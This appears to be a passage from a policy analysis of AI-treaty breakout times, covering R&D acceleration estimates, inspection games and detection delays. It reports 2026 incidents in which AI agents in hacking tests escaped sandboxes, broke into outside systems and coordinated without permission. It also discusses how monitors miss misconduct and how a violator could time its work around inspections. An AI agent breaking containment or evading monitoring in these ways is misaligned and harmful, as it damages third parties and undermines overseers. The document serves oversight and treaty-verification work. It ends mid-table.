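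Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's results. METR relied publicly on an index that Anthropic adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At those speeds, four weeks of undetected research would produce as much progress as 6 to 11 weeks at the earlier rate.

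The estimate depends on how the analyst handles the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the result to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to score and probably the easiest to improve on.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. The cause matters more for breakout time than the 1.9 figure does, because a speed-up from AI could grow as the AI improves, while one from hiring or a single good idea would probably level off.

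Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used it on a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety work, which an inspector would need to know to enforce Dean and Larsen's cap.

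Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was slightly more reassuring than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

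The acceleration could also be a one-time gain from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same gain a year later. That would fit the lower figure for all developers, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It would not explain why METR attributed most of the current speed to AI after seeing the redacted evidence, though anyone outside the company has to take that judgment on trust.

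### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind measured

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents worked unaided and succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

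A rough calculation converts these success rates into speeds. Suppose that agents finish a share s of the tasks in no time at all, people do the rest at their old pace, and all tasks are equally long. The work then goes

**1 ÷ (1 − s)**

times as fast. At 46% this gives 1.9, close to METR's figure for Anthropic, though the match is probably a coincidence, since the two companies measured different things. At 25% it gives 1.3. To work ten times as fast, agents would have to handle 90% of the tasks, and to work thirty times as fast, 97%. The last few percent therefore matter enormously. A company could spend a long time at modest multipliers and then accelerate sharply when its agents learn the few jobs that still wait for people.

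Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in capability gains. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

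Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer work, or a contribution that offset slower progress elsewhere. The October finding is stronger evidence about the period it covers, because it rests on a measured trend and the later remark includes no number. The finding also shows that having AI write most of the code does not guarantee faster progress.

The steepest acceleration appears in OpenAI's data on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the new rate, the loss falls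 as much in nine months as it previously did in five years.

That sevenfold change is not an acceleration multiplier of seven. Loss leaves out the later stages of training, which can add a great deal of capability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no speed-up to match the faster fall in loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

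The cause is also in dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI struggled for two years to train larger base models and then solved the problem. The gains from two years of ordinary human research would then have arrived at once, around March 2026. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation. If it is correct, OpenAI was catching up, and the rate should fall again. Several more models on the same steep line would make this explanation hard to defend.

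### Can research keep accelerating on the same chips?

All of these measurements are well below a multiplier of 10 or 30. Those figures come from models in which agents do nearly all of the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out an influential model of this kind in 2025 for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They ask whether better software could drive an intelligence explosion if the number of chips stayed fixed.

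The argument rests on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more agents, or cleverer ones, so research effort grows. But the easy improvements come first, so each further improvement takes more effort. The balance between these effects is described by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above one, and more time if r is below one.

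In the simplest form of the model, agents do all the research and effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling then takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 weeks, the results are:

| Value of r | Sixth doubling takes | All six take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 88 weeks | 286 weeks |
| 1 | 20 weeks | 120 weeks |
| 2 | 3.5 weeks | 60 weeks |

An inspector who saw only the first doubling could not distinguish these cases. Eth and Davidson thought that r could plausibly exceed one. In later work for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that a software-driven explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The average multipliers would be more than three and more than ten, respectively. A sustained multiplier of 30 is therefore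 an extreme case even among people who take the explosion seriously.

Skeptics reply that agents can't test ideas by thinking about them. An experiment occupies chips, and a thousand times as many ideas will wait in the same queue. The disagreement comes down to how well extra labor can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. Greenblatt's formula, which the estimates for caps used, allows labor to do this without limit. An alternative keeps the same weights but makes labor and computing poor substitutes for each other:

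**speed = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labor + 0.45 ÷ computing).**

| Research labor, with computing fixed | Speed under Greenblatt's formula | Speed if labor substitutes poorly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times | 13 times | 2.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 45 times | 2.2 times |

Under the second formula, no number of agents can make research more than 2.2 times as fast. The ceiling depends on the numbers chosen, but there is always one if experiments are indispensable. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate the relationship between labor and computing from data on leading AI companies. The two looked like substitutes in their main analysis, but like complements when they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. The second result supports the idea of a bottleneck. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026)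 concludes that bottlenecks could dampen the acceleration but that some speed-up is plausible.

The estimate that eight chips were enough for about half of the innovations in two well-known models suggests that agents could find many ideas with little hardware, which is evidence against a tight bottleneck. Agents may also waste fewer experiments. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model rewrites the code that trains a small AI model so that the code runs as fast as possible. Anthropic's best model in May 2025 made the code about 3 times as fast, and its best model in April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast. Faster training code allows more experiments on the same chips. But this was a small, clearly defined problem, and leading companies have already spent years speeding up their own training code.

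Real companies already seem to be gaining much less progress from AI than the speed-up in labor would suggest. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's finding that progress is now twice as fast and estimates that labor has sped up about tenfold. Some progress comes from larger amounts of training computation, which AI has not accelerated. If that accounted for half of progress before, the other half, better methods, must now come three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test those methods, so if labor and computing power matter equally, labor must have sped up by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas are getting harder to find.

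Staff reports have been a poor guide to the speed-up from AI, so the informal reports from Anthropic's staff, which put it at about twelve, are only weak support for the estimate. When Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold increase in output in March 2026, the company expected the true effect to be smaller. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

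Cotra's calculation can support either side. If tenfold labor has only doubled progress, computing power is already holding research back. But labor could soon be far more than ten times as fast, and Cotra argues that naively extrapolating compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

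Tadepalli suggests that AI may account for less of the acceleration, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic increased its researchers' chips in proportion to their productivity, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half. Tadepalli infers this from a model, without records of how Anthropic used its chips. The source of the acceleration matters for violations because a company that secretly reassigns many chips could reproduce the gains from both AI labor and extra chips, while a covert project with a fixed stock of hidden chips would get only the gains from AI labor.

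Adding chips brings diminishing returns too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a company with 3.5 times as much computing power as a rival might do research 1.9 times as fast with equally capable AI. If the same relationship held at larger scales, a tenfold speed-up from chips alone would require about 90 times as many chips. A violator therefore couldn't achieve a tenfold speed-up just by taking chips from customers, and would also need much better agents.

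### From faster research to a decisive advantage

Research progress becomes decisive when other states can no longer stop or reverse what the violator does with it. Making forty weeks of progress in four weeks would not necessarily be decisive, because the violator might have a list of better training methods but no model trained with them.

Training such a model takes time. gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest pretraining runs. Faster thinking doesn't shorten a run that is already under way, although better algorithms could let the violator plan a shorter one. Suppose that a decisive model requires 52 weeks' worth of ideas, then 13 weeks of training and 4 weeks to put it to use:

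| Speed of research | Finding the ideas | Training and use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 26 weeks | 17 weeks | 43 weeks |
| 10× | 5 weeks | 17 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 30× | 2 weeks | 17 weeks | 19 weeks |

Raising the multiplier from 10× to 30× saves only three weeks. METR's figure of 1.9 compares finished models, so it already includes the time they took to train, and adding the 17 weeks to an estimate based on it would count that time twice. The 17 weeks apply to estimates that use large multipliers from models of research labor.

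A violator might avoid the long training run by improving a model it already has. Much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. This training can also improve a model gradually, so there may be no single moment when the new model is finished.

The violator then has to run the model at a useful scale. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and could run roughly nine times as many AI workers if the two countries' models were equally good. A covert project with a brilliant model but few chips could run only a few AI workers. They might matter a great deal in research or strategy, but much less in running an economy or defending every network at once.

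How quickly those workers could give a violator power depends on what they do. Building weapons or factories takes months or years, even with excellent designs. Cyberattacks could come much sooner. In the first weeks of Anthropic's defensive program, Project Glasswing, its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, faster than the software's owners could fix them. A violator could keep such vulnerabilities secret and use them in attacks.

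A company would not necessarily have to wait for new hardware. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that a company would build most of its data centers before an intelligence explosion began, and that machines serving customers look much like machines running research agents. The post calls a secret explosion somewhat unlikely, but argues that a small team directing thousands of agents could carry one out in a few months. It also concedes that training powerful models might require contact with customers, which would make secrecy harder.

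Drafters have to decide which of these stages counts as breakout. If they fear a training method that a few researchers can memorize, breakout comes when the agents find it, and the final training run and deployment give no extra warning. If they fear an AI system that can withstand sanctions and sabotage, breakout comes later, so they have more time.

### Weeks, months or years

Breakout times vary widely across the available estimates. Nobody knows how much progress would be decisive, so the table shows how long a violator would take to make one and three years' worth of ordinary progress at a constant multiplier.

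| Basis for the multiplier | Multiplier | One year of progress | Three years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | about 1 | 52 weeks | 156 weeks |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 | 37 weeks | 111 weeks |
| METR, Anthropic | 1.9 | 27 weeks | 82 weeks |
| Upper end of METR's interval for Anthropic | 2.8 | 19 weeks | 56 weeks |
| Rapid intelligence explosion | 10 | 5 weeks | 16 weeks |
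| Extreme intelligence explosion | 30 | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |

In the earlier example, monthly audits led to a response within ten weeks, and automatic alerts led to one within about five weeks. At every measured research speed, both responses would come in time, even if a single year's worth of progress were decisive. Breakout within weeks would require research to speed up by a factor of about ten or more, which happens only in the explosion models. At about 10×, the response to a monthly audit would come too late if one year's worth of progress were decisive, but in time if it took three years' worth. At 30×, the response to an automatic alert could also come too late.

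The measured speeds probably overstate what a hidden violation could achieve today. They describe a whole company with all its staff, its best models and most of its chips available, while the two thousand agents in the running example have only what their managers can conceal. But a violator could save time by skipping human review of code, which Anthropic expects to become a bottleneck as agents write more of it. The violator would then risk ending up with a model it could not trust.

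For an agreement that began now, the evidence favors breakout in months or years. The evidence is much weaker for a long-term agreement, because the multiplier has been changing and informed people have misjudged it. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt, whose formula assumes that labor and computing can substitute for each other fairly well, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

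The most useful measurement would show whether agents can keep speeding up research when computing power is fixed. A company could give several comparable teams the same number of chips and different amounts of agent labor, then compare how much each improved a standard model. If ten times the labor made research about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times made it 13 times as fast, breakout in weeks would be a serious possibility. If both gave about the same speedup, experiments would be what limits research speed. The teams would need to work on frontier-sized problems, since small experiments might hide the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu's second analysis suggests.

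Inspectors would also want to know whether the multiplier rises as models improve. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how companies divide their computing power, how researchers spend their time, and how people with AI compare with people without it in randomized trials. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much research AI carries out, how well people oversee agents, and where the computing power goes. It would be especially informative to compare two successive models built with similar amounts of computing power but with much better agents helping to build the second.

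No single indicator is enough. Pretraining loss is precise and hard to saturate, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, and a limit on loss would push companies toward that kind of training. Tests of research ability capture more but are becoming saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

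Measurement also takes time. At a multiplier of 1.9, the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic equaled about 21 weeks of progress at the ordinary rate. At a multiplier of ten, they would have equaled more than two years. Treaty parties that waited for the result before shortening the inspection interval would then probably shorten it too late.

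## How long violations and incidents go unnoticed in practice

Breakout time is one side of the timeliness test. The other side begins with detection time, for which several incidents in 2026 provide real figures. In each incident, AI agents broke into other organizations' computers without authorization from the company running the agents. The companies did not intend the break-ins, so the incidents differ from treaty violations in motive, but they show how long a company can overlook what its own agents are doing.

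When other states rely on the company to tell them about a violation or incident, detection time is how long the company takes to notice it and then report it. Better instruments can help the company notice sooner, but how quickly it reports depends on its own choices and the law.

### Three break-ins and their dates

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three Claude models reached the internet during tests of their hacking skills, from environments Anthropic believed were sealed off. They then gained access to the systems of three organizations. The earliest cases date to April. Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and had found all three cases by the next day.

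OpenAI's incident also began in hacking tests. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to July 11–13. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI, and the company connected that activity to the intrusion the next day.

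In the third case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12 and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these dates from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's public announcement on September 24.

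| | Anthropic's tests | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity began | April (earliest case) | July 11 | June 19 |
| Company noticed | July 24 | July 20 | By August 12 |
| Company told the victims | July 27 | July 20 | September 10 |
| Public learned | July 30 | July 16, from Hugging Face | September 24 |
| **Delay in noticing** | 12–16 weeks | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| **Delay in telling** | 3 days | Less than a day | At least 29 days |

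The length of the Hugging Face delay depends heavily on which event counts as the start. The agents had reached the internet by July 8, which would make the delay 12 days. At a security conference in August, OpenAI staff traced the origins of the breach to May 7 (Fortune, 2026), which would make it 74 days. An agreement against unsupervised research would probably count from May, because agents were already trying to get around their limits then.

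### What kind of check found each case

Anthropic found its cases, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach, by reviewing stored records, which was effectively a delayed audit. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and needed about a day to find the intrusions, so almost all of the delay came from nobody having looked earlier. If Anthropic had run the same review every month, it would have found the April cases within about a month.

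Anthropic's review also covered every run in which Claude could have reached the internet. Only six, or about 0.004%, led to intrusions. By the earlier formula, a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only a 12% chance of including any of the six. To find such rare but serious events, inspectors would need software that goes through all the records.

OpenAI's review was far larger and covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Both companies started looking because of the Hugging Face incident. Without it, the April intrusions might have gone unnoticed much longer. Inspections at fixed intervals would at least not depend on an incident elsewhere to prompt them.

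The victims were an unreliable source of warnings. Hugging Face noticed within days, but the two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. In one test, a model published a harmful package on PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic learned of the episode only from its July review. An automatic check can therefore work quickly without identifying who was responsible.

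### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's technical report lists signs of trouble that instruments and staff had picked up well before July 19.

| Date | Sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and saw agents using the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity | Staff traced it to a hacking test and decided not to stop the test |
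| July 5 | An internal server failed and set off another alert | Staff found a serious compromise and took the server offline; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of June 27 came one day after agents had compromised the server and two weeks before they compromised Hugging Face, which was about as fast as the automatic alerts in the earlier example. Staff identified the right test but misjudged how serious the activity was. The incident response managers still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

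This suggests that an alert alone would not ensure that inspectors recognize a treaty violation. They might receive a correct alert within a day, then lose three weeks because they classified it as ordinary test behavior. They could require a pause after every such alert, but false alarms would then interrupt honest work.

Stopping the agents also took time, even though OpenAI controlled all of the machines involved and wanted the activity to end. OpenAI took its first containment measures by July 20 but did not stop all training and use of the main model until July 25. On July 29 it shut down another version from the same family, which it had missed.

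### Why the news traveled slowly

The 29-day delay in the Medicare case was OpenAI's decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company said it wanted to finish investigating before reporting in full to the agencies, and admitted it should have shared its early findings sooner.

OpenAI had sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal five days after the email. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, which was 92 days after the breach itself. In 92 days, a violator would make about 25 weeks of ordinary progress at METR's multiplier of 1.9 for Anthropic, and two and a half years' worth at a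 multiplier of ten.

A treaty could easily avoid some of this delay by naming a contact in each government who is on duty at all hours and has the authority to alert ministers, and by requiring a short first notice before the full investigation. Neither measure would help if the company chose to stay silent. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

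Even when a company admits an incident, outsiders may struggle to check its account. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked OpenAI on August 10 for logs of the incidents it had disclosed in July. The company replied on August 31 without releasing them. Inspectors with a right to the logs could have started checking the account three weeks earlier.

Independent testers can report incidents without waiting for the company to do so. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Such testers can report what they see in their own tests, while resident evaluators can also observe a company's everyday research.

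### How closely Anthropic watches its agents

Companies have begun to measure their own monitoring. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how well it oversees its agents, as part of a proposal that other developers report the same measurements. It tracks coverage (the share of agent activity that passes through a monitor), review latency (how long a review takes) and how often the system escalates a case. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary, gives these results for August:

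| Measure | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agent activity that passed through a monitor | 100% |
| Activity blocked | 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000 |
| Cases reviewed by people | About 50 a week |
| Agents active at once on the most widely used internal platform | About 30,000 |

Blocks take effect without waiting for human review, so the speed of review matters mainly for activity that the monitors let through. Reviewers have little spare capacity to intervene in that activity. If the two thousand agents in the running example each triggered one review in a week, reviewers would face 40 times their usual number of cases. They would also need to recognize that the cases were connected, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in time.

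Full coverage also depends on what the company counts. Anthropic's figure of 100% is for agents on its internal systems. The intrusions that began in April came from tests on separate infrastructure, without the monitoring that Anthropic normally applies to its public models. An inspector would therefore need a list of every place where agents run to judge how much the figure covers.

Monitoring can also lapse unnoticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, a filter that Anthropic had built to catch dangerous biology requests never ran on a system for collecting feedback from contractors. Staff had changed a setting to turn off blocking, which also turned off the record of what the filter would have flagged. Anthropic had stored the conversations, so it could partly make up for the failure by searching them, though nearly a year late. It found no misuse that had given anyone practical help.

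Coverage also doesn't measure how often a monitor recognizes misconduct. OpenAI and Anthropic test their after-the-fact monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are invented records of an agent doing something harmful. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that outsiders can't judge the results from what the companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these records, but later filters may discard some flagged records before a person sees them. For example, if monitors flagged 90% of attacks and later filters dropped half of those, only 45% would reach a reviewer. Park's two remedies are to publish detection rates for known misbehavior and to let independent testers try to defeat the monitoring.

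### The deadlines in state laws

Some US state laws limit how long companies can take to report AI incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California began requiring companies in January 2026 to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report them within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long one can go unnoticed.

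The Medicare dates show how much difference this makes. The breach might not have met either law's definition of a critical incident, and the reports go to U.S. state officials, not foreign governments. But suppose a treaty adopted the same deadlines and OpenAI first noticed the breach on August 12.

| Deadline after noticing | Australia learns by | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | September 10 | 83 |
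| 15 days | August 27 | 69 |
| 72 hours | August 15 | 57 |

Even the stricter deadline would have left an eight-week delay. A 72-hour rule would have changed almost nothing for Anthropic's incidents, because the company told the victims three days after it found all the cases.

A duty to search for violations and incidents would shorten the time they go unnoticed. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If an annual audit were the only check, it would come an average of six months after the start of a violation that began at a random time. Such audits could help show whether a company reports its incidents honestly, but they are far slower than the monthly audits and two-week disclosures that supporters of delayed audit propose.

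### How a secret violation would differ

The companies in these cases kept their records, searched them voluntarily and published embarrassing results. A government that approved a violation would do none of this. It could keep the work off monitored systems, coach employees and dispute every finding. It could also delay disclosure indefinitely, so other states would have to detect the violation themselves.

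They would also lose the help of victims. Hugging Face raised the first public alarm because agents had attacked its servers, but a company could secretly train a better model on its own chips without touching anyone else's computers. The dated cases, like the known undeclared nuclear sites, include only those that somebody found. The nuclear sites, some of which stayed hidden for years, may be a better guide to covert projects.

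At declared sites, however, treaty monitors could notice problems sooner than these companies did. The intrusions took place in tests where the companies had deliberately switched off many safeguards, and no outside inspector was reading the logs. Anthropic thinks monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI later ran the automatic review system it already used in its products on some of the records from the Hugging Face incident, and found that it would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. Inspectors who could require such a system in every declared data center might cut the delay in detection from weeks to hours, provided someone acted on the alerts.

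## Would late detection still deter, and could states respond in time?

Late discovery can deter a violator only if other states could still punish it. Cankaya's condition for deterrence leaves out the possibility that the penalty comes too late. Including two more probabilities in the condition can account for this.

### What a violator would weigh

Let G be what a government gains if its violation reaches breakout, and P the penalty that other states threaten. Let q be the chance that they stop the violation before breakout, and s the chance that they can still impose the penalty afterwards. Assume that somebody always discovers the violation eventually. If others stop the violator in time, it gains nothing and pays P. If it succeeds, it gains G and pays P with probability s. Cheating is therefore a bad bet when

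**P × [q + (1 − q) × s] > (1 − q) × G.**

Suppose that the gain from a violation (G) is 100 and the penalty (P) is 150. If inspections are too slow to stop any violations, q is zero and only the late penalty can deter. It deters if it is certain (s = 1), because 150 exceeds 100, but not at s = 0.3, because the expected penalty falls to 45. If the other states could stop 60% of violations in time (q = 0.6), violations would be deterred even at s = 0.3, because the expected penalty would be 108 and the expected gain only 40.

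In fact, a much smaller chance of stopping the violation would be enough. Rearranging the condition gives the minimum:

**q > (G − sP) ÷ [G + (1 − s)P].**

| Chance that a late penalty still works (s) | Minimum q when the gain is 100 | Minimum q when the gain is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 85% |
| 30% | 27% | 86% |
| 0% | 40% | 87% |

Whether late penalties work matters a great deal when the penalty exceeds the gain from a violation, but hardly matters when the gain is far larger, because the violation would be worthwhile even if the penalty were certain. A government that expects lasting dominance might be in this position.

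The gain from cheating also depends on what everyone else does. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the incentive to cheat quietly is enormous, because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. Inspections can reduce that gain, and *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) accounts for their effect on the value of cheating as well as on the chance of detection. For example, a project that has to stay small to avoid notice is worth less to its owner.

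### When inspectors should visit

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with a limited number of visits and an opponent who may cheat. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, traces the field to arms control studies in the 1960s. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes between inspectors who want to find a violation as early as possible and those who must find it within a critical time, after which the violator has won. For an AI agreement, the critical time would be the breakout time minus the time needed to confirm the violation and respond.

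For the first aim, suppose that inspectors carry out full audits at the beginning and end of a 60-day period, with one extra visit in between. If the violator knows that the visit falls on day 30, it can start just afterwards and have 30 days before it is detected. If inspectors instead choose the date at random in the best possible way, and the violator can't tell whether the visit has happened, the average detection time falls to about 22 days (60 ÷ e, where e is about 2.718). With two extra visits, random timing reduces it from 20 days to 13.

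This advantage disappears if the violator can watch for the visit and start afterwards. The average then returns to 30 days, and a fixed visit at the midpoint works as well as a random one. Data center staff would notice inspectors arriving or asking for stored data, so inspectors could hide their timing only when they check records they already hold.

Random visits also lengthen the maximum time a violation can go undetected. If the extra visit happens on day 1 and the violation starts on day 2, it continues undetected for 58 days. States that want to guarantee a limit on this delay should therefore prefer regular visits, while those that only want to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile can accept some long gaps.

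*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) analyzes the second aim, in which a late discovery counts as a failure. Divide a year into L periods, each as long as the critical time, and let inspectors make k visits in periods they choose at random. If β is the chance that a visit misses a violation, and there are no false alarms, Avenhaus and Krieger's version of the result is that cheating does not pay when

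**k ÷ L > 1 ÷ [(1 − β) × (1 + P ÷ G)].**

Avenhaus and Krieger illustrate this with a night watchman on a 12-hour shift. A burglary takes 15 minutes, so the shift has 48 periods. If a burglar loses three times as much when caught as the loot is worth, burglary stops being profitable at a threshold of 12 rounds per shift, or an average of one an hour, even though the watchman would catch only a quarter of burglaries.

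With a gain of 100, a penalty of 150 and visits that never miss, the threshold is 40%. This matches the figure for s = 0 in the table above, because both calculations assume that a late penalty has no deterrent value. If breakout takes 56 days and confirmation and response take 28, the critical time is 28 days, and a year has 13 such periods. Six random visits a year would deter a violator, whereas guaranteed detection would take 13. If each visit had only an even chance of recognizing the violation, deterrence would take 11.

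The calculation assumes that the violator decides in advance when to cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes games in which the violator can count the visits as they happen. If inspectors had used all six visits by September, the violator could cheat safely until the end of the year. An agreement should therefore avoid a fixed annual quota, or at least let inspectors exceed it.

Publishing the rate of inspections while keeping the dates secret can still help. Avenhaus and Krieger note that when false alarms are unavoidable, an inspector who announces a strategy and sticks to it can sometimes make compliance the better choice where an unannounced strategy would not. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) study an employer checking on a worker and find that random inspections are best when honest work mainly delays breakdowns, and regular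 ones when it mainly speeds up breakthroughs. Compliance with an AI limit looks more like the first case, since its main purpose is to prevent harm.

### Three inspection systems against three breakout times

In the comparison below, states have 14 days to respond under every system. Unlike in the earlier example, confirmation is also faster when detection is faster, partly because inspectors have fewer records to examine. The table leaves out the few minutes an alert takes to arrive.

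| | Monthly audits | Two-week audits | Continuous alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, worst case | 30 days | 14 days | 0 days |
| Confirmation | 14 days | 7 days | 2 days |
| Response | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| **Total** | **58 days** | **35 days** | **16 days** |
| Breakout in 56 days | 2 days too late | In time | In time |
| Breakout in 28 days | 30 days too late | 7 days too late | In time |
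| Breakout in 14 days | 44 days too late | 21 days too late | 2 days too late |

At the measured speeds of AI research, breakout would take longer than any of the three times in the table, even if one year's worth of progress were decisive. The table therefore describes a future in which research has become much faster.

A system that fails in the worst case may still deter. Suppose that inspectors keep the same average frequency but decide each day at random whether to audit, with a chance of 1 in 30 or 1 in 14. The violator then learns nothing useful by watching past audits. To stop it, inspectors must begin an audit within w days, where w is the breakout time minus the time for confirmation and response. If τ is the average interval in days, the chance of this is

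**1 − (1 − 1/τ)ʷ.**

| Breakout time | Audits every 30 days on average | Audits every 14 days on average | Continuous alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
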